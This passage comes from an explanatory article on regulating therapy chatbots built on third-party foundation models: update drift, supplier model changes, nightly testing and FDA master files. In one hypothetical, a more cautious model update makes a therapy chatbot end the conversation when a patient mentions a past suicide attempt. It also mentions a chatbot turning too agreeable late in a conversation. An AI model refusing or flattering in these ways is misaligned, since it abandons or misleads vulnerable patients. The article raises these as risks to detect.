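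A series of small losses is harder to catch. Suppose each of five updates makes the chatbot worse by 0.05 standard deviations. Each would probably pass a comparison with the version before it, yet together they would remove 0.25, more than Rejoyn's advantage over its sham. The maker should also compare each version with the results of the original trial. This comparison is weaker because the patients may differ, but the original model may no longer be available for a direct one.

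Lenz explains that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new verification of a released device. Because a chatbot's performance can also drift between updates, the plan should schedule tests at regular intervals as well.

### Suppliers' updates and master files

A supplier may change the foundation model without the chatbot maker's agreement or knowledge. Hall Render notes that foundation models can affect when a device refuses to answer and what content it allows, and that the device's maker may have little access to information about them. For example, a supplier might make its model more cautious about self-harm. That could improve a general assistant, but it might cause a therapy chatbot to end the conversation when a patient mentions a past suicide attempt.

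According to Covington, the FDA is asking what contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to suppliers' model updates. Innolitics recommends staying on a fixed model version and negotiating notice of changes, and has proposed rerunning a standard set of tests every night to detect unannounced changes. Nightly tests cost little to run and would probably detect a sudden rise in refusals, but they would be less likely to detect that the chatbot had become slightly too agreeable by the fortieth message of a conversation. Staying on a fixed version only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually withdraw old models.

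The FDA has also suggested voluntary master files on foundation models. A supplier would send confidential information about its model directly to the FDA, and a chatbot maker could refer to the file in its application with the supplier's permission. FDA reviewers could then read details that the supplier would not show its customers. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared this to a drug company using another firm's capsule, which the FDA needs to know about to assess the drug.

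According to Innolitics, the FDA would like such a file to include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its safeguards, and commitments to give notice of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the chatbot maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

For therapy chatbots, the notice of updates may be more useful than the rest of the file, because the maker learns from it when to test again. But the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose, and a therapy company is a small customer to most of them. A maker that can't get a promise of notice could run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where the model changes only when the maker changes it. Limbic already uses adapted versions of one such model, Llama 3,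 in the software around its main model. The maker would then have to maintain the model itself and might have to accept a less capable one.
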